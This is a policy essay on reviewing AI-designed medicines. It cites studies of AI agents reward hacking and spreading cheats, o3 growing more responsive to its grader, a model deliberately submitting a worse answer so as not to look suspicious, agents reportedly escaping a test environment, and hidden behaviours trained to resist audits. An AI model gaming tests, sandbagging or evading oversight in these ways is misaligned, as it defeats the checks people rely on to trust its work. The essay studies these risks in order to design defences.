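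Such attempts can harm others outside the test. InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test.

AI agents also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

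This matters for the whistleblower formula in the Ranbaxy case, which treats each person who knows of a fraud as an independent chance of exposure. A hundred AI agents working on a drug would not count as a hundred independent witnesses. But Vaid measured whether agents copied a cheat, not whether they reported it, so an agent that refused to copy one might still not report it.

### What a model believes about its grader

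A high score does not show why a model earned it. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model seeking the grader's approval behaves the same as one trying to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model. They trained the first on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows the leaders' wishes, and less often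 if it follows the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores a model's outputs and the model shifts towards those that score well. An early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points.

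This is good evidence that more training of this kind made o3 more responsive to its grader, since the two copies differed only in their invented beliefs. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, because the versions came from a training run without safety training. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

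Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model might treat an instruction about the grader as a test and act accordingly. Some models still treated the situation as a test. One decided to favour users because it thought graders would reward that, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

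Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of this behaviour. In tests aimed at it, two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model took such actions without reasoning about the grader. AISI's models also often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

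Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation. A version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Laboratories that invented animal data were caught partly because their numbers were too tidy, and the model was trying to avoid similar suspicion.

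### Gaming a test without wanting harm

None of these experiments found a model that aimed to harm people. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive, and some models seem to have misunderstood the rules. An AI that games its tests is closer to the falsifier, or to whoever diluted the heparin, than to an adversarial designer, because its aim is to pass and any harm is a side effect.

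The distinction affects what a regulator should do. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. So if a designer does what the grader rewards, a better test produces a better product. An adversarial designer would instead look for harm that the better test still misses.

Gaming could still make medicines more dangerous. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 products are harmful, and a test catches 900 of those. If an AI revises and resubmits the 900 and repairs them all, 100 harmful products remain, or 0.1%. If 30% of its revisions change only what the test measures, another 270 harmful products get through and the share rises to 0.37%. A second test that the AI had not seen would still catch 90% of the 370, because nobody designed them to pass it. The AI's gaming is therefore much easier to deal with than an adversary who has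 prepared for both tests.

An AI can revise a drug in this way only against tests that give quick feedback, such as computer predictions and laboratory measurements. It cannot rerun a Phase III trial until it gets the intended result.

The evidence doesn't rule out worse motives. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek its grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal. Both kinds of model behave alike as long as someone is grading them. A model of the second kind could pass a drug company's tests for years, and its scores wouldn't distinguish it from an honest model.

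### Searching a model for a hidden behaviour

Auditing games are probably the closest experiments to a review of an adversarial design. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it. In 2025 Anthropic organised a game where teams searched one model for a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models to compare auditing methods.

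Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted the behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers collected the questions that drew out confessions and used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

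The auditor was itself an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model for a fixed time and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 trials per set.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
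| Conversation, plus control over how the model's reply begins | About 35% |
| Conversation, plus a helper AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The best method was a black-box test that put the model in many different situations. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did little for the harder ones. Access to a product's internals is of limited use if nobody can interpret them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

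The auditor's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With the best method, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. The method helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and its advantage largely disappeared after the tougher of the two kinds of training against confession. That training used questions like the auditor's, as a designer might use published tests for practice.

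Combining different methods looks more promising than repeating one. Ordinary conversation revealed a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 audits. Transcripts from the other automated auditor revealed it in 41 of 64, even though they did worse overall. If the audits were independent, two rounds of ordinary conversation would reveal the tendency about 46% of the time, and one round of each method would reveal it about 74% of the time. The same reasoning supports using orthogonal tests on a drug.

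In some ways, the game was easier than drug review. The auditor did not have to establish that there was something to find in each model. It had ten guesses and could question the model as often as time allowed. Because there was something to find in every model, the success rates do not show how often an auditor would report a finding when there was nothing to find. The auditor was also a small, fast model, and a stronger one might have done better.

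### Can people check a cleverer designer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that people will not be able to judge a much more capable system's outputs by inspecting them. The system would evaluate possibilities that its inspectors could not follow, and its outputs would have effects in a world that nobody fully understands. An inspector might understand each part of a plan and still have no idea what it would lead to.

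Drug trial results support part of this argument even when no designer is hostile. About 70% of drugs advance from Phase I, about 33% from Phase II, and 25% to 30% from Phase III, according to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites. Multiplied together, these rates mean that only 6% or 7% of drugs advance through all three phases, even though experts examined every one and judged it worth testing in people.

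Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633, for example, is easier than finding the two factors from 8,633 alone. Similarly, people who could never invent a drug can measure whether it lowers blood pressure. On this view, a reviewer need not match the designer's ability and can use other AI systems to look for faults.

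John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, denies that this holds in general. A counterexample from computer science is that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. This is relevant to the adversarial case because a designer can choose something that is easy to produce but hard for the evaluator to check.

The disagreement is smaller once it is clear what the evaluator has to establish. A well-run trial is enough to show that a drug lowers blood pressure, and this is much easier than designing a drug that does so. Showing that a drug never does serious harm would require ruling out every kind of serious harm, in every patient, for as long as people take it. That may be harder than designing a drug that sometimes causes such harm.

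The *AuditBench* results fit this fairly well. Sheshadri and colleagues could plant a behaviour with 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary ones to keep the model's other behaviour normal. Even the best tools missed the planted behaviour in 42% of audits. Producing the flaw was easier than finding it, as Wentworth would expect. But the researchers knew what they had planted, so to confirm that the training had worked, they wrote 50 situations designed to bring it out and could then measure it in every model. That supports Christiano, at least for an evaluator who already has the right suspicion. A drug reviewer who suspects a particular harm is in a similar position, but one who suspects nothing has to guess what to test for.

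Yudkowsky's claim is harder to test. The auditor found more than a third of the hidden behaviours through ordinary conversation, so inspection has some value. But people chose those behaviours, and the models that had them were no more capable than the auditor. A designer who understood the audit better than the auditor did would presumably be harder to catch, but how much harder is unknown. The auditor's lower success rate against models with tougher training gives only a hint.

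A more hopeful view is that drugs can be tested without settling this dispute, because a randomised trial measures a drug's effects whether or not anyone understands them. There is no equally trusted way to show that an AI system is safe before its release, so an AI-designed drug may be easier to check than the AI that designed it.

The audits partly support this view, since the best tools also observed behaviour without explaining it. But those tools worked by putting the model in many unusual situations, whereas a trial mostly follows one plan, which the designer may know, and misses any harm outside that plan. A trial is a strong answer to Yudkowsky's point about inspection but a much weaker one to Wentworth's point about designers who choose the hard case.

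Unlike a molecule, an AI designer can also be questioned before anyone takes its drug. Suppose that 1% of such designers had a harmful hidden aim, and that an audit detected it 58% of the time and never flagged a harmless designer. About 0.42% of the designers that passed would still have the aim. The audit would therefore cut the risk by a little more than half, which is useful but far less than the tenfold cut from a good test for honest error. The cut would be smaller for designers trained to resist audits.

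## Which steps of review still work, one at a time

An audit of an AI designer can miss a harmful aim, so most of the protection has to come from reviewing the medicine itself. Drug review combines two kinds of check. In a conformity check, reviewers determine whether the tablets match the application and whether the sponsor tested them as it reported. In a design check, they assess what the medicine does to people, assuming every tablet is exactly as described.

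An adversarial designer puts the harm in the design, where conformity checks can't find it. Regulators still need those checks, because otherwise the designer could take a harmless drug through the trials and then sell a different one. Suppose conformity checks would catch such a switch 90% of the time, and design checks would catch a harmful design 30% of the time. A designer who knows both figures would submit a harmful design and escape 70% of the time. Raising the conformity figure to 99% would leave that chance of escape the same. If it fell to 20%, the designer would switch drugs instead and escape 80% of the time. Honest errors occur in both the design and the manufactured product, however good the checks are, so improving either check would catch more of them.

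### Signatures, audits and inspections

A signed statement protects patients if the signer knows the truth and fears the penalty for lying. When an AI system has designed the drug, the executive who signs may believe the statement even if it is false, and may not have written it. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists generative AI among the tools that applicants use or are exploring to draft submissions and answer queries.

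A regulator could ask sponsors to declare which AI systems worked on a design and what information those systems had about the planned tests. The declaration would cost little, and if one drug turned out to be harmful, investigators could quickly find the others from the same source. It would not expose a hidden aim. A stronger measure would be to make sponsors pay for serious harm even when they were not at fault. This would also raise the price of good drugs and keep some off the market, and its effect would be limited because a company can only test for harms it thinks of.

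Data audits would not catch a harmful design if the data about it were true. They are still worth doing, because a trial with invented patients provides no evidence about any design. Auditors need access to records, though, and RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* describes two ingredient makers that refused to hand over any.

An audit would achieve more if it included a fresh analysis of the raw data. The sponsor's report covers the questions in the trial's plan, but the data may contain a pattern that nobody planned to look for. If several independent teams analysed each trial by different methods, the audit would become partly a design check. This would take a lot of analysts' time, reduce patients' privacy somewhat and produce many false alarms.

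Inspections of factories and trial sites make it harder to switch products or invent patients, as long as the people who might do so can't predict the visits. But inspections can't find a harmful design either.

In April 2026 the FDA started a pilot of one-day inspections. It had completed about 46 by the end of the month, and most found the site compliant, according to the FDA (2026). The agency picks sites by product type, past results and kind of operation, and leaves out the riskier and more complex ones. Investigators can stay longer if they find something. The short visits do not replace standard inspections. The law firm briefing *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (Hogan Lovells, 2026) adds that AI helps identify the low-risk sites.

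Choosing sites for full inspection by how risky they look is a sensible way to catch honest errors with few staff. However, anyone who wanted to avoid a full inspection would try to look low-risk. The remedy is to choose some sites at random. If a regulator oversees 1,000 sites and can do 100 full inspections a year, it could inspect the 80 riskiest-looking sites and 20 chosen at random from the other 920. Each of those 920 would have about a 2% chance of a full inspection in any year, or about 20% over ten years. That is a weak check on any one site, and most of the 20 random inspections would find nothing.

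The FDA would struggle to add many visits anyway. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and was still recovering from the previous year's departures. It is reorganising its inspections, with a new council to settle issues that cross its centres, according to the 7 August edition of Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026). Better coordination may save some staff time, but it doesn't let inspectors see more on each visit.

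### Measuring the drug and having someone else make it

Testing a product against its specification assumes that the specification describes a safe drug. It may not if the designer's own data shaped it.

Since the 1970s, the FDA has relied more on controlling how factories work than on testing what they make, partly because large-scale product testing was then hard to staff and equip. Manufacturers generally test their own batches before releasing them, and the agency adds inspections and surveillance (FDA, *Ensuring Quality and Access*, 2026). The Enhanced Approach for Sampling and Testing (EAST), announced in November 2026, moves some of the testing from manufacturers to the FDA. This improves protection against a company like Ranbaxy and, if the FDA chooses the right tests, against another heparin adulterant.

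The size of the gain depends on details the FDA has not publicly settled. A spokesperson did not answer Roy's questions about how the agency would select drugs or how, beyond posting results online, it would hold makers of inferior drugs accountable. The pharmacists' association NCPA wants to know how much notice pharmacies and wholesalers will get before they hand over samples (*Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program*, 2026). Long notice would give a dishonest supplier time to choose what to send.

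To guard against an adversarial designer, an independent laboratory could write the specification and require the tests to account for everything in the product, much as the revised heparin standard requires parts of the spectrum to be empty. This would catch only ingredients that the application does not mention, and each new drug would need its own methods and reference samples.

Independent manufacture goes further. The designer hands over complete written instructions, and a manufacturer with no ties to the designer buys its own materials, makes the drug and supplies both the trials and the pharmacies. The drug therefore contains nothing that the instructions leave out. Wisconsin's lottery would have had this protection if someone other than Eddie Tipton had compiled and installed the reviewed code.

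The protection weakens if the manufacturer depends on the designer's software, equipment or materials for some step. It is still a conformity check, because a manufacturer that faithfully follows harmful instructions makes a harmful drug. It helps design checks mainly by giving reviewers a full description of the product and good reason to believe it.

The extra cost might be modest for a simple tablet, because contract manufacturers already make many drugs for other companies. But small changes in the manufacturing process can change a complicated medicine such as an antibody. If the independent batch differed from the designer's, a regulator would have to decide whether the cause was deceit, poor instructions or ordinary variation. Using only the independent manufacturer's product in human trials would avoid much of this problem, but trials would start later and the designer would have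 to share trade secrets.

### Laboratory and animal tests

These are the earliest design checks, and they assume that a drug that would harm people usually has visible effects on cells, tissues or animals. This assumption is only roughly true for honest errors, and an adversarial designer would try to make it false.

The designer's chances depend on whether they can try a test in private before submitting. Suppose a harmful design has a 1% chance of passing a computer test by luck. A designer with a copy of the test can run it on 1,000 variants, expect about ten to pass, and submit one of those, so the test gives no protection against this designer. An animal study takes money, animals and months of work, so it would be hard to repeat in private on 1,000 variants. If the study catches 90% of harmful designs, it will probably catch this one too, unless whatever let the variant pass the computer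 test also lets it pass the animal study.

Regulators are moving towards tests that are easier to rehearse. The UK government says its medicines regulator, the MHRA, is preparing to assess computer simulations that predict how a medicine may behave before patients take it. EMA's report lists simulated trials among the uses of AI that applicants raised in 2025. If the threat is honest error, there are good reasons for this shift. Most drugs that reach human trials fail, so better simulations would spare patients and animals. MHRA's *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (2025) also says that spotting risks earlier with AI can cut developers' delays and costs.

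Some replacements for animal tests don't have this weakness. The FDA scheduled a workshop for September 2026 on using genetic sequencing to find contaminating viruses and microbes in biological medicines, which would also reduce animal testing. Sequencing tests the actual product and can detect contaminants nobody listed in advance, so it may be a better conformity check than the animal test it replaces.

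A regulator could protect a simulation by keeping its own version private and limiting each applicant to one run. It could also choose a few laboratory or animal studies after the sponsor has submitted the final design. Either would take more time and money, and honest companies would lose a cheap way to discard their own bad drugs early.

### A trial run by an independent body

A randomised trial is the strongest check on a drug's design because it can measure harms that nobody predicted. An independent body would choose the hospitals, get the drug from the independent manufacturer, assign the patients, and record and analyse the outcomes. Rodwin recommended independent trials to counter self-interest. If the designer may be adversarial, the sponsor should also submit a final design before the body writes the protocol, which should include a wider mix of patients and longer follow-up than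 usual.

This order avoids a conflict with the law on public registration, which stops sponsors from quietly changing what a trial was meant to measure. Once the design is final and someone else is making the drug, the designer can read the protocol but can no longer change the drug in response. The designer might still guess much of the protocol in advance, so the body would have to depart from standard protocols in ways that are hard to predict.

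The FDA approved 46 new drugs and biological medicines in 2025 (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 26 June 2026). If 25% to 30% of drugs advance from Phase III, 46 approvals require about 150 to 185 candidates. At $250 million per candidate, their Phase III trials cost about $38 billion to $46 billion. Sponsors already pay for such trials, so a public body could collect most of the money as fees. The extra cost would come from longer follow-up, a wider range of patients and any wait for the body.

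In June 2026 the US health department announced Operation Trailblazer, a set of measures to accelerate drug development. One of them is a proposed FDA pilot in which qualified outside institutions would work with sponsors to develop and review the protocols for first trials in people. An outside institution may notice something the sponsor missed, but it can't independently review a protocol it helped write. The pilot would be a better safeguard if one institution helped write the protocol and another reviewed it.

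The initiative also includes draft guidance on when a single main trial, with confirmatory evidence, is enough. A second trial can have a different protocol, with other kinds of patients or longer follow-up, so it may reveal a harm that the first could never show. Dropping it loses that chance even if the total number of patients stays the same. Against an adversarial designer, the difference in protocols is more valuable than one would expect from the number of patients alone.

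### Widening use in steps

After approval, a company can normally sell a drug to anyone whose doctor prescribes it. A regulator could instead limit the number of patients at first and raise the limit as evidence comes in. This assumes that any harm will appear among the early patients before the limit is raised, and that someone will connect it with the drug.

In the earlier example, a trial of 15,000 people missed a harm that later affected 2,000 of 10 million patients. Suppose the harm is fatal. If only 100,000 people are allowed to take the drug in the first year, the regulator should expect about 20 deaths. If doctors recognise the cause, the regulator can halt use of the drug before the other 1,980 people die.

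Delaying a good drug, though, can cause many deaths. If the drug saves one life a year for every 1,000 patients, making 9.9 million people wait a year causes 9,900 deaths. If 1% of such drugs carry the hidden harm, the delay prevents only about 20 deaths per drug on average. To prevent as many deaths as the delay causes, the harmful drugs would have to kill about one patient in ten, and do so early enough for the first patients to give warning.

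The case for gradual release is therefore strongest where waiting does little harm, such as with a new pill for a condition that several drugs already treat. Choosing the early patients at random, as in the trial, would make the evidence much better because the patients still waiting would form a comparison group, but many patients would resent the lottery.

| Step | Checks the product or the design? | What it assumes | Value against an adversarial designer | Most useful change | Main cost |
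|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements and penalties | Product | The signer knows the truth and fears punishment | Very little | Declare which AI systems helped, and keep their records | Paperwork; more if sponsors are liable without fault |
| Audits of the data | Product | Wrongdoing leaves a mismatch | Confirms that other evidence is real | Independent teams analyse the raw data | Analysts' time and false alarms |
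| Factory and site inspection | Product | Something is wrong at the site | Makes a switch harder | Full inspections at random | Many visits that find nothing |
| Measurement against the specification | Product | The specification describes a safe drug | Makes a switch harder | Account for everything in the product | New methods for each drug |
| Independent manufacture | Product | The instructions are complete and the maker has no ties to the designer | Nearly rules out undeclared changes | Use it from the first human trial | Delay and lost trade secrets |
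| Laboratory and animal tests | Design | The harm shows in a standard test | Low if the designer can rehearse | Choose some tests after the design is final | Time, animals and extra studies |
| Independent randomised trial | Design | The harm occurs within the trial | High within its limits | Write the protocol after the design is final | Longer and broader trials |
| Gradual widening of use | Design | Early patients show the harm in time | High for harm that appears before the next step | Choose early patients by lot | Good drugs reach most patients later |
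| Monitoring after approval | Both | Someone notices and reports the harm | Limits the damage, but only after people are hurt | Follow all early patients instead of waiting for reports | Data collection and privacy |

### Tests that applicants do not know about

One proposal is to keep some tests undisclosed, as the EPA did with car makers after the Volkswagen scandal.

The main objection to secret tests is that they are unfair. A company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about, and if it fails, it may not be able to tell whether the test was any good. Scientists outside the agency could not check the method, and an official who disliked a company could pick a harsh test. Secrecy also makes it harder to reproduce the result, which is the normal way to settle a scientific dispute.

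Most of this objection disappears if the regulator hides only which tests it will run. It could publish a library of 200 tests and run 20 of them, drawn by lot, on each drug. A harmful design would have about an 11% chance of escaping detection if 20 of the 200 tests could reveal it, and an 81% chance if only two could. A designer who has prepared for all 200 would always escape, so the regulator would need to add tests regularly and keep some of them unpublished until it has used them.

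If each of 20 tests wrongly fails 1% of sound drugs, about 18% of sound drugs would fail at least one. A failure should therefore start an investigation instead of ending the application.

A regulator could show that it had not picked a test to suit a grievance by publishing a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code calculated from the text, before opening the application. Tipton's altered file had the same checksum as the original, but nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a modern cryptographic hash. After testing, the regulator would publish the plan so that anyone could check it against the code, and another laboratory could repeat the test on stored samples. Each test would become public after its first use, so the regulator would have to keep paying for new ones. The proposal seems fair enough with these safeguards, and undisclosed tests would be a useful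 addition to EAST.

### Designs that people can explain

The other proposal is to accept only designs simple enough for people to explain. Reviewers would have to understand what each part of a product is for and why the product should work, without taking the designer's word for it. This would make it harder for a designer to include a part whose purpose nobody could check.

A product that is simple to describe can still have complicated effects. Thalidomide is a small molecule, and the chemical that killed Massengill's customers was even simpler. Reviewers could have known the structure of either without foreseeing the harm. An explanation can also be convincing and wrong, especially if the designer supplies it. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that regulators' tools for auditing AI models and evaluating how explainable they are lag behind the use of AI.

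The rule would also have kept out good medicines. Aspirin was sold for about seventy years before researchers explained in 1971 how it works. If the rule excluded a third of new drugs, the United States would lose about 15 of its 46 approvals in a year like 2025. Half of that year's approvals were for rare diseases, whose patients often have no alternative.

A milder version makes more sense. Regulators could prefer the simpler of two equally good designs, and ask for a longer trial or a slower release when nobody can explain why a design works. Patients with no other treatment could still get the unexplained drug. Companies would have a reason to look for an explanation, since having one would save time, but every drug would still need a randomised trial, however plausible its explanation.

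### AI in the reviewer's chair

Drug reviewers now use AI systems too. The FDA launched its staff assistant, Elsa, in June 2025 and was soon using it to speed up protocol reviews and choose inspection targets. By December, more than 70% of staff used it, and the FDA was adding AI agents for tasks such as pre-approval reviews and validating reviews. According to Hogan Lovells, the health secretary told Congress in April 2026 that over 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools.

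Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026 the health department told employees to stop using Claude after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of AI. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that Google's Gemini, already available in Elsa, was to become its main model. One FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was much better at reviewing studies and doubted that Gemini could replace it.

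Elsa 4.0 followed in May, along with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff used to upload documents to Elsa, but the FDA's chief AI officer said it now "sits on top of our data". The agency says that Elsa does not train on companies' data and that experts verify all its inputs, analysis and output. FDA officials have said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule out letting it do so in the future.

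European regulators mostly use AI to search past cases, draft text and automate routine work. EMA's search tool, Scientific Explorer, has covered applications for new human medicines more fully since March 2026. Sweden's regulator offers its European colleagues a set of tools, including one that answers regulatory questions and one that helps assessors apply safety data from known molecules to new ones. In Britain, the MHRA has one tool that finds common faults in past applications and another that checks manufacturing documents in "seconds instead of hours", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA*. The MHRA is also spending £1 million on a pilot of AI for scientific advice, trial assessments and licensing, in which people make all the final decisions.

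AI review tools could catch things that tired reviewers miss. FDA officials think AI is good at spotting odd patterns in imports, including signs of adulteration for profit. But a second reviewer adds most when its mistakes differ from those of the first reviewer and the designer. If a sponsor used the same model as the FDA, the two copies would probably share blind spots even if neither was hostile. If the model had a hidden aim, the reviewing copy might share that aim and not report what it recognised.

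Suppose that 1,000 harmful designs reach a regulator and that human reviewers who read the files themselves catch half. An AI reviewer with different blind spots catches 80% of the other 500, which leaves 100. If the AI shares the designer's blind spots and catches none, 500 remain, as they would without AI. If the human reviewers also trust the AI's summary, read less of the evidence, and so catch only 200 of the 1,000 designs, 800 remain, which is 300 more than without AI.

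There is some reason to worry about that last case. Athni (2026) warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that reviewers who rely on AI may lose the skill to notice its errors, and that a single error could spread through a review now that the systems are connected. The first version of Elsa sometimes invented studies. The FDA's assurance that experts verify everything is also hard to reconcile with its staffing. Checking every step of an analysis can take about as long as doing it, and the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, though it later rehired some.

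For now, designer and reviewer probably overlap most in the paperwork, because general models write and summarise documents but design few drugs. Even so, a sponsor that knows which model the FDA uses can test a draft application on it before submitting. Hogan Lovells already suggests that companies check how "AI-ready" their applications are. That advice is harmless for an honest company, but following it is also a way to rehearse for the FDA's review.

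A regulator could require sponsors to name the models they used and then review the application with a model from another developer. That would reduce the overlap without removing it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The FDA's switch to Gemini came out of a political dispute, and nothing suggests that independence from sponsors' models played a part. Nor is it clear who would set such a rule. The FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have all left, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

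The agency could also take cheaper precautions, such as having reviewers read a random share of applications without AI, which would keep up their skills and show what the AI had missed. It could also plant known flaws in copies of old applications and count how many its staff and software find, though the count would cover only the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. Undisclosed tests should stay out of HALO, where the reviewing model itself might read them. The FDA kept its files away from Elsa in the tool's early days, but its concern then was that Anthropic's engineers would see them, according to a reviewer in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

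### What goes first when time is short

The FDA's changes in 2026 mostly add checks on the product (EAST and the one-day inspections) and lighten checks on the design (the single-trial default, the faster route to first trials and the move from animals to simulations). This may be a reasonable trade-off if the threats are honest error and falsification, but it weakens the steps that matter most against an adversarial designer. One exception is the FDA's decision in May to ask for fewer clinical studies of generic inhalers. A generic copies a design that patients have already used for years, so omitting a study weakens the review less than it would for a new drug.

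Competition for trials adds to the pressure for speed. Operation Trailblazer is partly a response to the United States losing trials to China, though Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, doubts that it will be enough. Britain now approves trials in 41 days on average and some lower-risk ones in 14. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers for very quick reviews of favoured drugs, but none after its commissioner left in May. The health department says the voucher pilot continues.

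An emergency would push much harder in the same direction. Regulators would drop the slowest steps first, and these are mostly design checks: long follow-up, lengthy animal studies, a second trial and gradual release. Signed statements, data audits and batch tests take days or weeks, so regulators would probably keep them. Reviews of records could replace factory visits, as some already have.

Follow-up is the hardest of these steps to replace. In 2020 the FDA asked the makers of COVID-19 vaccines for a median of two months' follow-up before it would consider emergency authorisation. A trial that follows 30,000 people for two months collects 60,000 person-months of data, the same as one that follows 5,000 people for a year. If the risk is constant, the two trials are about equally good at finding a rare harm. But an adversarial designer would not keep the risk constant, and the larger trial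 has no data from after the second month.

Regulators could decide before an emergency which steps they will not drop. A randomised trial should be one of them, with follow-up that continues after authorisation. Gradual release might add much less delay than usual, because supplies of a new medicine are often short at first and most people have to wait anyway. Doctors could then give out some of the early doses by lottery among people with equal need.
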